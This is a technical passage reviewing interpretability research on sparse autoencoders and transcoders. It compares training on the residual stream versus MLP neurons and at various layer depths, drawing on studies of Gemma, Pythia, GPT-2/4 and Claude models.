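Deleting one MLP layer's contribution usually does little harm, because the rest of the stream remains. Setting the whole stream to zero destroys everything the model has computed so far. The denominator is therefore usually much larger for the stream, so the same damage counts for much less.

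Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at four layers of Gemma-7B, an open Google model. They used MLP neurons only in a one-layer model, with no other site for comparison. Their gated autoencoders determine which latents are active separately from how strong they are, which avoids the usual penalty's tendency to make every activation too small. The table shows dictionaries of 131,072 latents at layer 20, chosen for similar L0. The original model's loss was 2.543.

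| Site | L0 | Loss with site set to zero | Loss with reconstruction | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 28.5 | 19.589 | 2.784 | 0.242 | 98.6% |
| MLP output | 24.4 | 2.688 | 2.560 | 0.018 | 87.8% |
| Attention output | 22.8 | 2.573 | 2.546 | 0.004 | 88.2% |

The stream dictionary has by far the best score for loss recovered, yet it raises the model's loss about 14 times as much as the MLP output dictionary does. Each percentage point of loss not recovered on the stream adds 0.17 to the model's loss, more than deleting the MLP layer does (0.146).

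At layer 27, the last in the model, both the baselines and the scores are reversed. Setting the MLP output to zero raises the loss to 26.1, while setting the stream to zero raises it only to 12.5. With an L0 of about 26 or 27, the MLP output dictionary recovers 96.5% and the stream dictionary 85.3%. The MLP output dictionary also increases the loss less in absolute terms, though both dictionaries increase it much more than at layer 20.

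Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing sites by the raw increase in loss. This avoids the distortion caused by the baseline, and the MLP output does much better by this measure. The comparison is still unfair, because a dictionary on one MLP output can only damage that layer's contribution, while a dictionary on the stream after layer 20 has to preserve the contributions of 21 layers.

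At layers 6, 13 and 20, gated dictionaries on the MLP output with an L0 between 24 and 45 each raised the loss by 0.011 to 0.025. If all 21 MLP layers up to layer 20 had similar dictionaries and the increases simply added up, the total would be between 0.2 and 0.5. The single stream dictionary raised the loss by 0.242, which is within that range, and it uses 28 active latents per token instead of 500 or more. Errors in successive layers may compound or partly cancel, so this rough calculation can't establish which site is better. It does suggest that most of the 14-fold gap arises because the stream dictionary has to reconstruct the combined output of many layers rather than the output of one.

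The same caution applies to Anthropic's four-layer table. At matched sparsity, the residual stream dictionaries recover a larger share of the loss, but if that share is calculated against the usual baseline, they probably still increased the loss more in absolute terms.

Researchers could repeat this comparison across whole models with suites such as Gemma Scope, but it would still leave out the MLP neurons.

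### Dead latents at the two sites

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found dead latents in dictionaries trained on MLP layers, apparently on the neurons. This was an early practical argument for using the residual stream.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the opposite in Pythia-2.8B, a larger model from the family Cunningham's team studied. Their early runs on its residual stream produced so many dead latents that they cut most of their dictionaries there to a quarter of the usual size. Even then, only 59% to 68% of latents stayed alive in the gated residual stream dictionaries at layer 20, compared with 98% to 99% in those trained on the MLP output at the same layer, which had four times as many latents. In most of the gated runs on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, nearly all latents survived at both sites.

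The two studies differ in training method, model size and MLP site, so they don't directly contradict each other. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw little pattern to which runs went wrong and called the problem unpredictable. Dead latents are therefore a poor reason to prefer one site in general, although a team might reasonably avoid whichever site gives it trouble with its own model and training method.

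### Human ratings

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still have latents that nobody can interpret. Rajamanoharan et al. asked researchers on their team and some colleagues to rate 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, 114 from each of the three sites. For each latent, a rater looked at the text that activated it most strongly, tried to write an explanation, and marked it interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. The raters didn't know which site a latent came from, except for Gemma's attention latents, which they rated separately.

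The ratings did not differ detectably by site ($p = 0.92$; differences at least this large would be very common even if the sites were equally interpretable). With so few latents per site, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it probably would have detected a large advantage for the stream. This is the best available evidence on whether people find the latents from one site easier to understand, and it gives no reason to prefer the stream to the MLP output. The study did not cover the neurons of a deep model.

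### Words with several meanings

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether a dictionary uses different latents for different meanings of a word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has two meanings, such as "space" for the universe and "space" for a gap between teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the same latent was most active on the shared word in both sentences.

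They trained dictionaries of 24,576 latents on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at layer 4 of GPT-2 small. The residual stream and the MLP output had higher F1 scores than the attention output. F1 combines recall, the share of pairs with the same meaning that activate the same latent, and precision, the share of pairs activating the same latent that have the same meaning. The attention output had higher specificity, the share of pairs with different meanings that activate different latents.

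Both scores are easy to inflate. Minegishi and colleagues calculate that a dictionary whose latents activate at random would have a specificity of almost 1, because it would almost never activate the same latent twice, but its F1 score would be close to zero. A dictionary that always activates one latent for "space", whatever the meaning, finds every pair with the same meaning and is right half the time, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Of three public dictionaries they tested, the one for GPT-2 small scored 0.73, and those for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B scored 0.59 and 0.60.

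The residual stream contains the word's own embedding, which is the same for every meaning, so a latent that only detects the word could earn a respectable F1 score without capturing any context. This makes the sites harder to compare. The team also used the same sparsity penalty at each site, and a given penalty has less effect where activations are larger, unless researchers rescale them first. The experiment gives some reason to think that attention outputs behave differently from the other two sites, but it doesn't distinguish the residual stream from the MLP output.

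### Automated scores and random models

Rating latents by hand is slow, so most studies use a language model. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 five pieces of text that activated a latent and asked it to explain the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on ten other pieces, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

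They applied this method at both sites. On the residual stream, the latents scored well above individual coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. On MLP layers, many latents still scored higher than neurons.

These results compare each dictionary with alternatives at its own site. They aren't a controlled comparison between the two sites, because the stream dictionaries had twice as many latents as the stream has dimensions, while the MLP dictionaries had only as many latents as the MLP has neurons. The sparsity penalties also differed, at 0.00086 for the stream and 0.00032 for the MLP. The method also skips any latent active in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments, so half of a dictionary could be dead without lowering its average score.

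A more basic problem is that a high score may reveal little about the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per dictionary, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the latent.

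In many settings, latents from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. Some measures of reconstruction were also similar. In a control where each occurrence of a token got fresh random noise instead of a consistent embedding, the explanations did little better than chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in small models, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

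The likely explanation is that latents for single words are easy to describe. In one untrained model, for example, one latent responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". An untrained model still passes on information about which token it received, so a dictionary can find latents like these even though the model has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents in random models stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models spread over more tokens in later layers. Some of the trained models' latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations, which suggests that they track a meaning and not just a word.

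The experiment covered only the residual stream, so it doesn't show whether scores at MLP sites have the same weakness. But a higher automated score for the stream would be weak evidence that the stream is the better site, because a dictionary there could score well by filling up with latents for common words. A fairer comparison would use random versions of the model at both sites, report how far the trained model's scores exceed the random model's, and check how token-specific the latents are.

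### Do the latents just copy earlier neurons?

Because the residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier MLP layers, a dictionary trained on it could learn latents that just copy individual neurons from those layers. The dictionary would then be unnecessary, since researchers could look at the neurons directly. To test this on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues randomly sampled latents from their dictionary of about one million and measured how strongly each latent's activations correlated with those of every neuron in every earlier layer.

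For 82% of the sampled latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which means it accounted for at most 9% of the variation in the latent. When the researchers inspected some of the best matches by hand, the neuron and the latent had almost nothing in common. They also had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random latents and 100 random MLP neurons, and the latents scored significantly higher on average. The problem with random models also applies to this score, but the latents did better in a manual inspection of 50 latents and 50 neurons too.

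The correlations rule out most of the latents being copies of single neurons, but an MLP dictionary might still have found the same features. If a feature is the sum of 12 neurons in one MLP layer that vary equally and independently, its correlation with each neuron is $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29. It would count among the 82%, but a dictionary trained on that layer's neurons could still find it. Few latents matched a single neuron in Anthropic's 2023 one-layer model either, even though its features could not be spread over several MLP layers.

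We would therefore expect a low correlation with every neuron from either ordinary superposition within one layer or superposition across layers. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to train dictionaries on the neurons of Sonnet's earlier MLP layers and search for latents that match those in the stream. Templeton and colleagues compared the stream's latents only with the neurons themselves.

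## Which depth holds the most abstract features

Comparing two sites at the same layer can't show which layer to use. Templeton and colleagues drew on earlier studies of MLP activations, including a recorded talk with "rough early thoughts" in its title, when they expected the middle layer to hold abstract features.

### Neurons at different depths

In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained language models of up to 64 layers with a modified MLP nonlinearity that made many neurons easier to interpret. In the larger models, early neurons often joined tokens into words. One fired on the "ing" of "Trending", a word the model receives as two tokens. Middle-layer neurons often responded to more abstract properties, and one fired on numbers only when they counted people. Late neurons often turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, as a step towards writing "stragglers".

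The team ran a blinded survey of 600 neurons, but it compared the modified models with ordinary ones rather than comparing layers. The pattern by depth came from informal browsing, and the researchers called it very preliminary. They could describe only the neurons they understood, and in ordinary models they had made almost no progress on the early layers. They did not say what fraction of the model counted as the middle.

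In a more systematic study, Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers for more than 100 features on the MLP neurons of each layer in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each classifier could use only a few neurons, sometimes just one. In early layers, many neurons each responded to many unrelated phrases. Three such neurons in one layer all fired on "social security", and the sum of their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else tested. The MLP weights also suggested much more superposition in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

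The middle layers contained most of the neurons that seemed to respond to a single property of a whole passage, such as being in French or in the programming language Go. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

This is weaker support for a middle-layer dictionary than it looks. The classifiers show where a feature has a neuron nearly to itself, but the feature can also be present at depths where it has no such neuron. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need dedicated neurons to find features. If early layers have more superposition, the autoencoder may improve most there on reading the neurons directly. "This text is in French" is also much less abstract than the features that Templeton and colleagues hoped to find, such as deception.

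Other research had pointed to the middle. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) cites several works that report changes about halfway through a language model. In one, simple classifiers trained on the activations improved fastest in the first half of the model. But they may have kept improving more slowly after that, so this doesn't show that the middle was best.

### Anthropic's eight-layer model

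In January 2024, Anthropic described dictionaries trained on the MLP activations of an eight-layer model. Latents in the last layer resembled those of a one-layer model. They fired in simple situations, often on a single token, and predicted plausible next tokens. Earlier layers had more abstract latents, such as one for text with strong emotions. Layers 4 to 6 seemed to the researchers to have the most high-level latents, though they had not done "a careful census".

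They listed 36 latents by layer. Counting how many of the descriptions are tied to one particular token or punctuation mark gives a rough picture:

| Layer | Latents listed | Tied to one token | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | "with" in emotional passages; a colon in news headings |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | causes of death; "him" in emotionally intense settings |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | progressive political messages; a question mark in simple social reasoning |
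| 6 | 9 | 1 | conflicts between people; nonverbal communication |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | Hebrew; email spam |

This is not a random sample, because the researchers were looking for latents relevant to safety. The layer 7 latents also show that a latent can respond to many different tokens without being abstract, since recognising Hebrew mostly requires recognising its alphabet.

Layers 4 to 6 come just after the midpoint of this model. If the numbering starts at 0, as a list ending at 7 suggests, they are the fifth, sixth and seventh of eight layers.

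This matters more for the residual stream than for MLP activations. A dictionary on MLP neurons describes what one layer computes, so the latents of layers 4 to 6 are found in those layers. The residual stream halfway through the model contains none of their output, while the stream after layer 6 contains the output of all three. If the eight-layer result applied in proportion to Claude 3 Sonnet, it would support training on the stream well past the middle, perhaps as late as seven eighths of the way through.

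This finding may not hold at the same relative depth in Sonnet, a much larger model whose abstract features could begin proportionally earlier. The 2022 observations of models with up to 64 layers are consistent with that but too imprecise to confirm it. Both sets of results come from MLP activations, so they are evidence only about depth, not about whether to use MLP neurons or the residual stream.

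### Why OpenAI trained closer to the end

A few weeks after the Sonnet paper, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published dictionaries that were also trained on the residual stream, but at a different depth. They used a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and one three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They wanted a layer close enough to the end of the network that it should contain many features, but not so close that it was specialised for predicting the next token.

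Both laboratories therefore expected the last layers to be a poor choice. Anthropic was looking for abstract features and chose a layer halfway through the model, while OpenAI wanted as many features as possible and chose a later one. OpenAI's choice fits the eight-layer result better than Anthropic's does.

Gao and colleagues ran tests at different layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. To test latent quality, they used dictionaries of 32,768 latents, with 32 active on each token.

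| Test | Where dictionaries did better |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Early layers, with some recovery in the last two |
| Damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the stream | Early layers |
| Explaining latents by short patterns of tokens | Early layers |
| Finding a latent that matches a known feature | Later layers |
| Removing one latent affects few output tokens | Later layers |

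No layer scores best on every test, and some of these trends are weak evidence about abstraction. Latents in early layers should be easier to explain by token patterns because they tend to respond to particular tokens. The last result also follows partly from layer position, since removing a latent near the output leaves fewer layers through which the effect can spread.

The fourth test, which is the most relevant, used 61 classification tasks. For each task, the researchers looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. The tasks included classifying the sentiment of reviews, the language of a text, people's occupations and moral judgements. Later layers did better, which suggests that features people care about become easier to isolate with depth, at least in a small model. But the tasks mix abstract properties with simple ones such as common word pairs.

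The researchers ruled out the final layer because, on inspection, early dictionaries trained there were worse than those trained at layer 8. They reported no comparison of layers for GPT-4, so they based their choice of a layer five sixths of the way through the model on the general argument and on results from a much smaller model.

Training dictionaries three quarters of the way through the model later became something of a convention. *ScopeSAE* (2026) calls this standard practice for dictionaries trained at a single layer, so it uses layer 11 of a small Llama model. For methods that choose among layers, it searches from one quarter to three quarters of the way through, on the grounds that early layers mainly combine tokens into words and deeper ones contribute more directly to predicting the next token.

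### Overlap between languages

A latent that responds to "small", "petit" and "小" must represent something more general than a particular word, so the overlap in active latents between languages is a useful measure of one kind of abstraction.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers measured it at each layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. They took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which latents were active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active latents for two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is

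$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Latents near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, and those in the middle were shared more often. Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet.

When Anthropic returned to this measure in September 2025, it found that the overlap grew with the length of the text. Longer texts might just set off more stray activations, so the researchers compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first ones, although sentences don't on average get longer through a paragraph. Unrelated last sentences overlapped less than unrelated first ones. Both results suggest that the model builds a richer representation of the meaning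 as the text goes on, which makes the overlap a more credible measure of shared meaning.

This is good evidence that abstraction of this kind peaks somewhere in the middle layers. But the latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, which describes what MLP layers compute, so they aren't a sample of the features a residual-stream dictionary would learn. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern, using the same kind of dictionary on models trained on different mixtures of languages. The models' features are largely shared across languages, and later layers convert them into a particular language.

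Evidence from the residual stream is more mixed. In *Qwen-Scope*, latents for toxic text overlap most between languages in the middle layers. This residual-stream result supports Anthropic's choice of a middle layer, but it covers only one narrow topic.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) surveyed about two million latents across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The 540 latents specific to one language were mostly in the middle and late layers, as were latents shared by two to eight languages. Latents shared by nine to fifteen languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

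The last result doesn't necessarily mean that early layers are more abstract, because a latent for digits or commas could be active in fifteen languages without representing any concept. Anthropic's measure partly avoids this problem by comparing translations with unrelated text, where latents for punctuation should overlap too.

### Other measures of abstraction

Some other measures rise through the model and then level off instead of peaking halfway. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) tests whether the activations of four language models distinguish concrete uses of a noun from abstract ones. It projects the activations onto a single direction and measures the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC reached about 0.90 in the middle layers and stayed there through the last layer.

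We would expect a plateau if features persist in the residual stream. By this measure, the middle is deep enough, but a layer three quarters of the way through would work equally well.

The later layers could still be worse for a dictionary, because new features compete for its latents. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) offers a partial example. In Gemma 3 4B, the number of latents that responded to at least one of the nouns tested rose from about 1,500 at layer 17, roughly halfway, to 3,500 at layer 24. The number that responded to several nouns from one category, and so might represent the category itself, rose slightly after layer 15 and then stayed level until a jump in the last layer. These category latents therefore became a much smaller share of the total between layers 17 and 24. Someone inspecting random latents would conclude that the model had become less abstract, even though there were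 as many category latents as before.

Other researchers describe features becoming steadily more abstract with depth. Laptev and colleagues write that latents in early layers often respond to characteristics of words, such as their first letters, while those in later layers are typically more high-level and guide the model's behaviour. The results of Heap and colleagues on trained Pythia models fit this pattern.

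*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that the complexity of latents, a property related to abstraction, peaked past the middle of a transformer trained on hospital records rather than language. The study used dictionaries of 3,072 latents at ten points in the residual stream, numbered 0 to 9. The latents' complexity score rose tenfold from layer 0 to layer 6, where latents responded to about 30 types of token on average. In two separate sets of records, explained variance was also lowest at layer 6 and partly recovered in later layers. This fits the idea that representations at layer 6 are furthest from individual tokens. But each token is an event in a patient's record, and a latent that combines 30 types of event could be an abstract medical concept or just a mixture.

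### Whether middle latents are easier to explain

Interpretability benchmarks disagree about the middle layers. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses 5,000 pairs of stories written by GPT-4.1, where both stories in a pair cover the same subject from contrasting perspectives. A dictionary scores well if at least one latent clearly distinguishes the two stories and at least one responds unusually strongly or weakly to their subject. Having many active latents lowers the score slightly. Among Google DeepMind's dictionaries for the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, those at layers 10 and 15 scored highest. At layer 12, dictionaries for attention, MLP and residual stream activations scored about the same, so this benchmark favours middle layers but doesn't favour the residual stream over attention or MLP activations.

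*SAEExplainer* (2026) suggests the opposite. It trains a language model to explain latents and tests the explanations at five depths of the residual stream in Gemma 2 9B. All three scores were highest 30% of the way through the model and dipped at 50%. From 70% to 90%, the explanations still matched the text that activated a latent, but they matched the latent's effect on the output less and less well.

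The dip could mean that latents halfway through the model are mixtures with no clear meaning, or that they represent abstract ideas, which are harder to put into words. *From Input to Output* (2026) somewhat supports the second reading. It compares explanations of latents at layers 0, 6, 18 and 24 of a model. An AI agent drafts each explanation, then refines it through further tests. Latents at layer 0 often responded to parts of words or to capital letters, those at layer 6 to associations between words, and many at layer 18 to deeper meanings.

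Layer 18 gained the most from refinement on a score for how well an explanation accounts for what a latent does. Its score rose from 2.62 to 3.94, matching the final score at layer 0, while layer 24 ended at 4.28. Many layer 18 latents therefore had a meaning that the agent could find with more work. A quick automated score may be lower for a layer because its features are abstract, even though researchers want that abstraction.

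### What Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 can show

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of residual stream dictionaries at several depths of a production model like Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. The language measurements on Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest, but they used a different kind of dictionary and tested only one kind of abstraction. A wider test is now possible on one fairly large chat model, Qwen3.5-27B, because *Qwen-Scope* includes dictionaries for all 64 of its layers.

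The Sonnet dictionaries did contain the abstract features that Templeton and colleagues hoped for. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. One responded both to code with security flaws and to general discussion of them. Anthropic contrasted the "depth, breadth, and abstraction" of these latents with the rather superficial ones from its earlier toy model. But Sonnet was also vastly more capable, and its dictionaries were far larger and trained on a different site, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layer choice.

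Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also found latents much deeper in GPT-4 that responded to one concept in several languages, and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. If either laboratory had looked only at its own dictionaries, it could have concluded that it had picked the right depth. Abstract latents at one depth show that the model represents abstract features there, but not that other depths have fewer or that the features first appeared at that layer.

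The number of abstract latents in a single dictionary also can't show which depth holds the most abstract features. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature even in Sonnet's middle layer. With so many missing, which features they found depends on the dictionary's size and training text as well as on depth.

To compare depths fairly, researchers would train dictionaries of equal size and similar sparsity at several layers, then have people rate random latents without knowing which layer they came from. They would count distinct abstract features as well as their share of all latents, because one can rise while the other falls. Small dictionaries would save compute. Training five with a million latents each takes less than a sixth of the compute needed for one with 34 million, excluding the compute for running the model,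 if each uses no more training tokens than the large one.

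## Which activations researchers chose afterwards

After the 2024 move, researchers chose activations mainly according to their purpose. Those who wanted to trace how a model computes its answers went back to the MLP layers, while those who wanted to audit or steer a model mostly stayed with the residual stream. These choices are indirect evidence of which reasons for the move lasted.

### Transcoders

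A dictionary on the residual stream describes a vector at one point in the model. It can show that the vector contains a feature for Polish surnames, but not how an MLP layer computed that feature. A dictionary on MLP neurons is closer to the computation, but it describes only the activations after the nonlinearity and doesn't show which inputs produce them. A transcoder covers the whole MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, with only a few latents active in between.

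| Dictionary | Reads | Rebuilds or predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on MLP neurons | one layer's neurons | the same neurons |
| Sparse autoencoder on the stream | the stream at one layer | the same vector |
| Transcoder | the stream entering one MLP layer | that layer's MLP output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the stream entering one MLP layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

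Templeton and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that they would ideally use transcoders. A month later, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) published the first full test in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, training transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their transcoders have the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an ordinary sparse autoencoder and differ only in the target.

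The new target makes it much easier to trace which latents activate another. Doing this with one sparse autoencoder before an MLP layer and another after it is hard because the influence passes through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response depends on the rest of the input. Removing a latent for Polish surnames on one text may show that it mattered there, but not whether a latent for English surnames would have the same effect on another text.

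With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent $i$ in an earlier layer to latent $j$ in a later one is

$$f_i(x)\,\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the earlier latent's activation, $d_i$ is the direction it writes to the stream, and $e_j$ is the direction the later latent reads. Only $f_i(x)$ depends on the text. The dot product is a fixed number that researchers can calculate from the weights. They can also replace $d_i$ with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary, to see which tokens activate a latent directly. For one latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so its likely role was clear before anyone looked at example texts.

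Dunefsky and colleagues also compared 50 random transcoder latents with 50 from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which. They trained the autoencoder on the MLP layer's input, so it was close to a residual stream dictionary. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder's, a difference that could easily be chance. But 16 of the 38 responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41. This fits the earlier evidence that some of a residual stream dictionary's latents represent the token embedding.

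### The advice to train transcoders instead

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. It also introduced a "skip" transcoder, which adds a linear map from the MLP's input to its output, so the latents need to capture only what the linear map doesn't. The table shows results with 32 latents active per token. The explanation score is a language model's accuracy on a highlighted-word test like the one Heap and colleagues used.

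| Model | Explanation score, autoencoder | Explanation score, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, autoencoder | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The smaller rise in loss comes from the linear map. On Pythia-160M, transcoders without it scored almost as well on explanations but raised the model's loss slightly more than autoencoders did (1.23%). With 64 active latents, they raised it nearly twice as much. The linear map isn't sparse and has no latents to interpret, so a skip transcoder is more accurate partly because it leaves some of the layer's behaviour unexplained.

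Paulo and colleagues advised anyone training more than one dictionary on a model to use transcoders on its MLP layers instead of sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. They had not tested residual stream dictionaries, so this advice rests on the finding by Balagansky and colleagues that dictionaries at neighbouring points in the stream learn similar features, which wastes compute. But neighbouring MLP layers have largely separate features. This is a good argument against training stream dictionaries at every layer of a model. It doesn't apply to dictionaries trained only at a single point halfway through, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, because there are no dictionaries at neighbouring points to duplicate their features.

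According to Paulo and colleagues, one disadvantage of transcoders is that researchers can't train them directly on the residual stream. The team therefore could not run the standard benchmarks for making a model forget a topic or concept, because these require latents that contain everything in the stream at a given position.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test of transcoders on a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder's latents matched those vectors better than the latents of an autoencoder trained on the MLP output, with an average cosine similarity 53% higher, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. The advantage could be smaller in an ordinary MLP layer, which may not have such a simple structure.

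### Cross-layer transcoders

A separate transcoder for each MLP layer still has the problem that led Anthropic to the stream. If several layers write parts of a feature, each part needs its own latent. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this by letting each latent write to many layers. A latent reads the stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output there and at every later layer:

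$$f^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W_e^{l}\, x^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{m}^{(l)} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_d^{k \to l} f^{(k)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the stream entering layer $l$'s MLP, and $\sigma$ sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero.

In the earlier made-up example, layers 10 and 11 each write part of feature $f$, in the directions $u$ and $v$ respectively. A cross-layer transcoder can represent $f$ with one latent that reads the stream before layer 10's MLP, then writes $u$ to layer 10's output and $v$ to layer 11's. Unlike a stream dictionary after layer 10, it can detect $f$ before the model has finished writing it, if a single direction in the stream before layer 10's MLP is enough to identify $f$.

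Ameisen and colleagues trained these dictionaries on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million latents, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. They replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the dictionary's predictions. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

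Even so, the substitute is too inaccurate to replace the model in general. To study a single prompt, the researchers kept the original attention patterns and added back the dictionary's errors. This reproduces the original output exactly, but the errors appear in the explanation as unexplained inputs. On one obfuscated request for malware, almost everything at the request's tokens was unexplained error, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

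Cross-layer transcoders give a much simpler picture of the computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of latents that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in layer 1. In graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

The shorter chain may also omit part of the model's actual computation. In the graph from the separate transcoders, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. If the model does work this way, the simpler explanation is wrong about the mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged.

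They describe the Copenhagen chain as amplification, so it is not evidence that several layers form features jointly. It does show that duplicated latents make computation harder to trace in practice, and that researchers can reduce the duplication without using the residual stream as the target.

Researchers tracing computation therefore still tried to address cross-layer superposition, one of Anthropic's reasons for choosing the residual stream in 2024, but they used a different method. Ameisen and colleagues considered sparse autoencoders a poor basis for circuits because these autoencoders "decompose representations rather than computations". That objection applies whether the autoencoder is trained on the residual stream or on MLP neurons.

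### Renewed interest in the neurons themselves

Ameisen and colleagues also tried using individual MLP neurons without a dictionary, keeping only those whose activations exceeded a threshold, and found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argued that this was an unfair test, because a neuron's activation doesn't show how much it affects the answer. They selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output instead.

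Their main test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to this preference, left the highest-ranked ones unchanged, and set the rest to their average activations. If the preference remained, the selected neurons were enough to produce it. They also set only the selected neurons to their averages, to check that the preference disappeared.

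A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, passed both checks almost perfectly. Circuits made from the latents of public sparse autoencoders were no smaller. But when the researchers ranked neurons with an older, noisier method of estimating effects, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents.

Much of the neurons' poor reputation in this kind of work came from earlier studies that used a questionable baseline, treating the coordinates of the MLP output as "neurons". Arora and colleagues found that circuits made from actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those coordinates. They suspected the cause was the neurons' privileged basis, which was already an argument for neurons in 2021. However, this result compares two sets of raw coordinates, so it doesn't show that a dictionary trained on neurons would be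 better than one trained on the residual stream.

In a harder example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 with large estimated effects, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These matched the groups that Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

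Some transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 public transcoders, for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, for latents that read and write almost the same directions as a single neuron. (Shabalin was among the researchers who had recommended transcoders in 2025.) These copies were rare in early layers, but in late layers they typically accounted for around half or more of all activations, despite being a minority of the latents.

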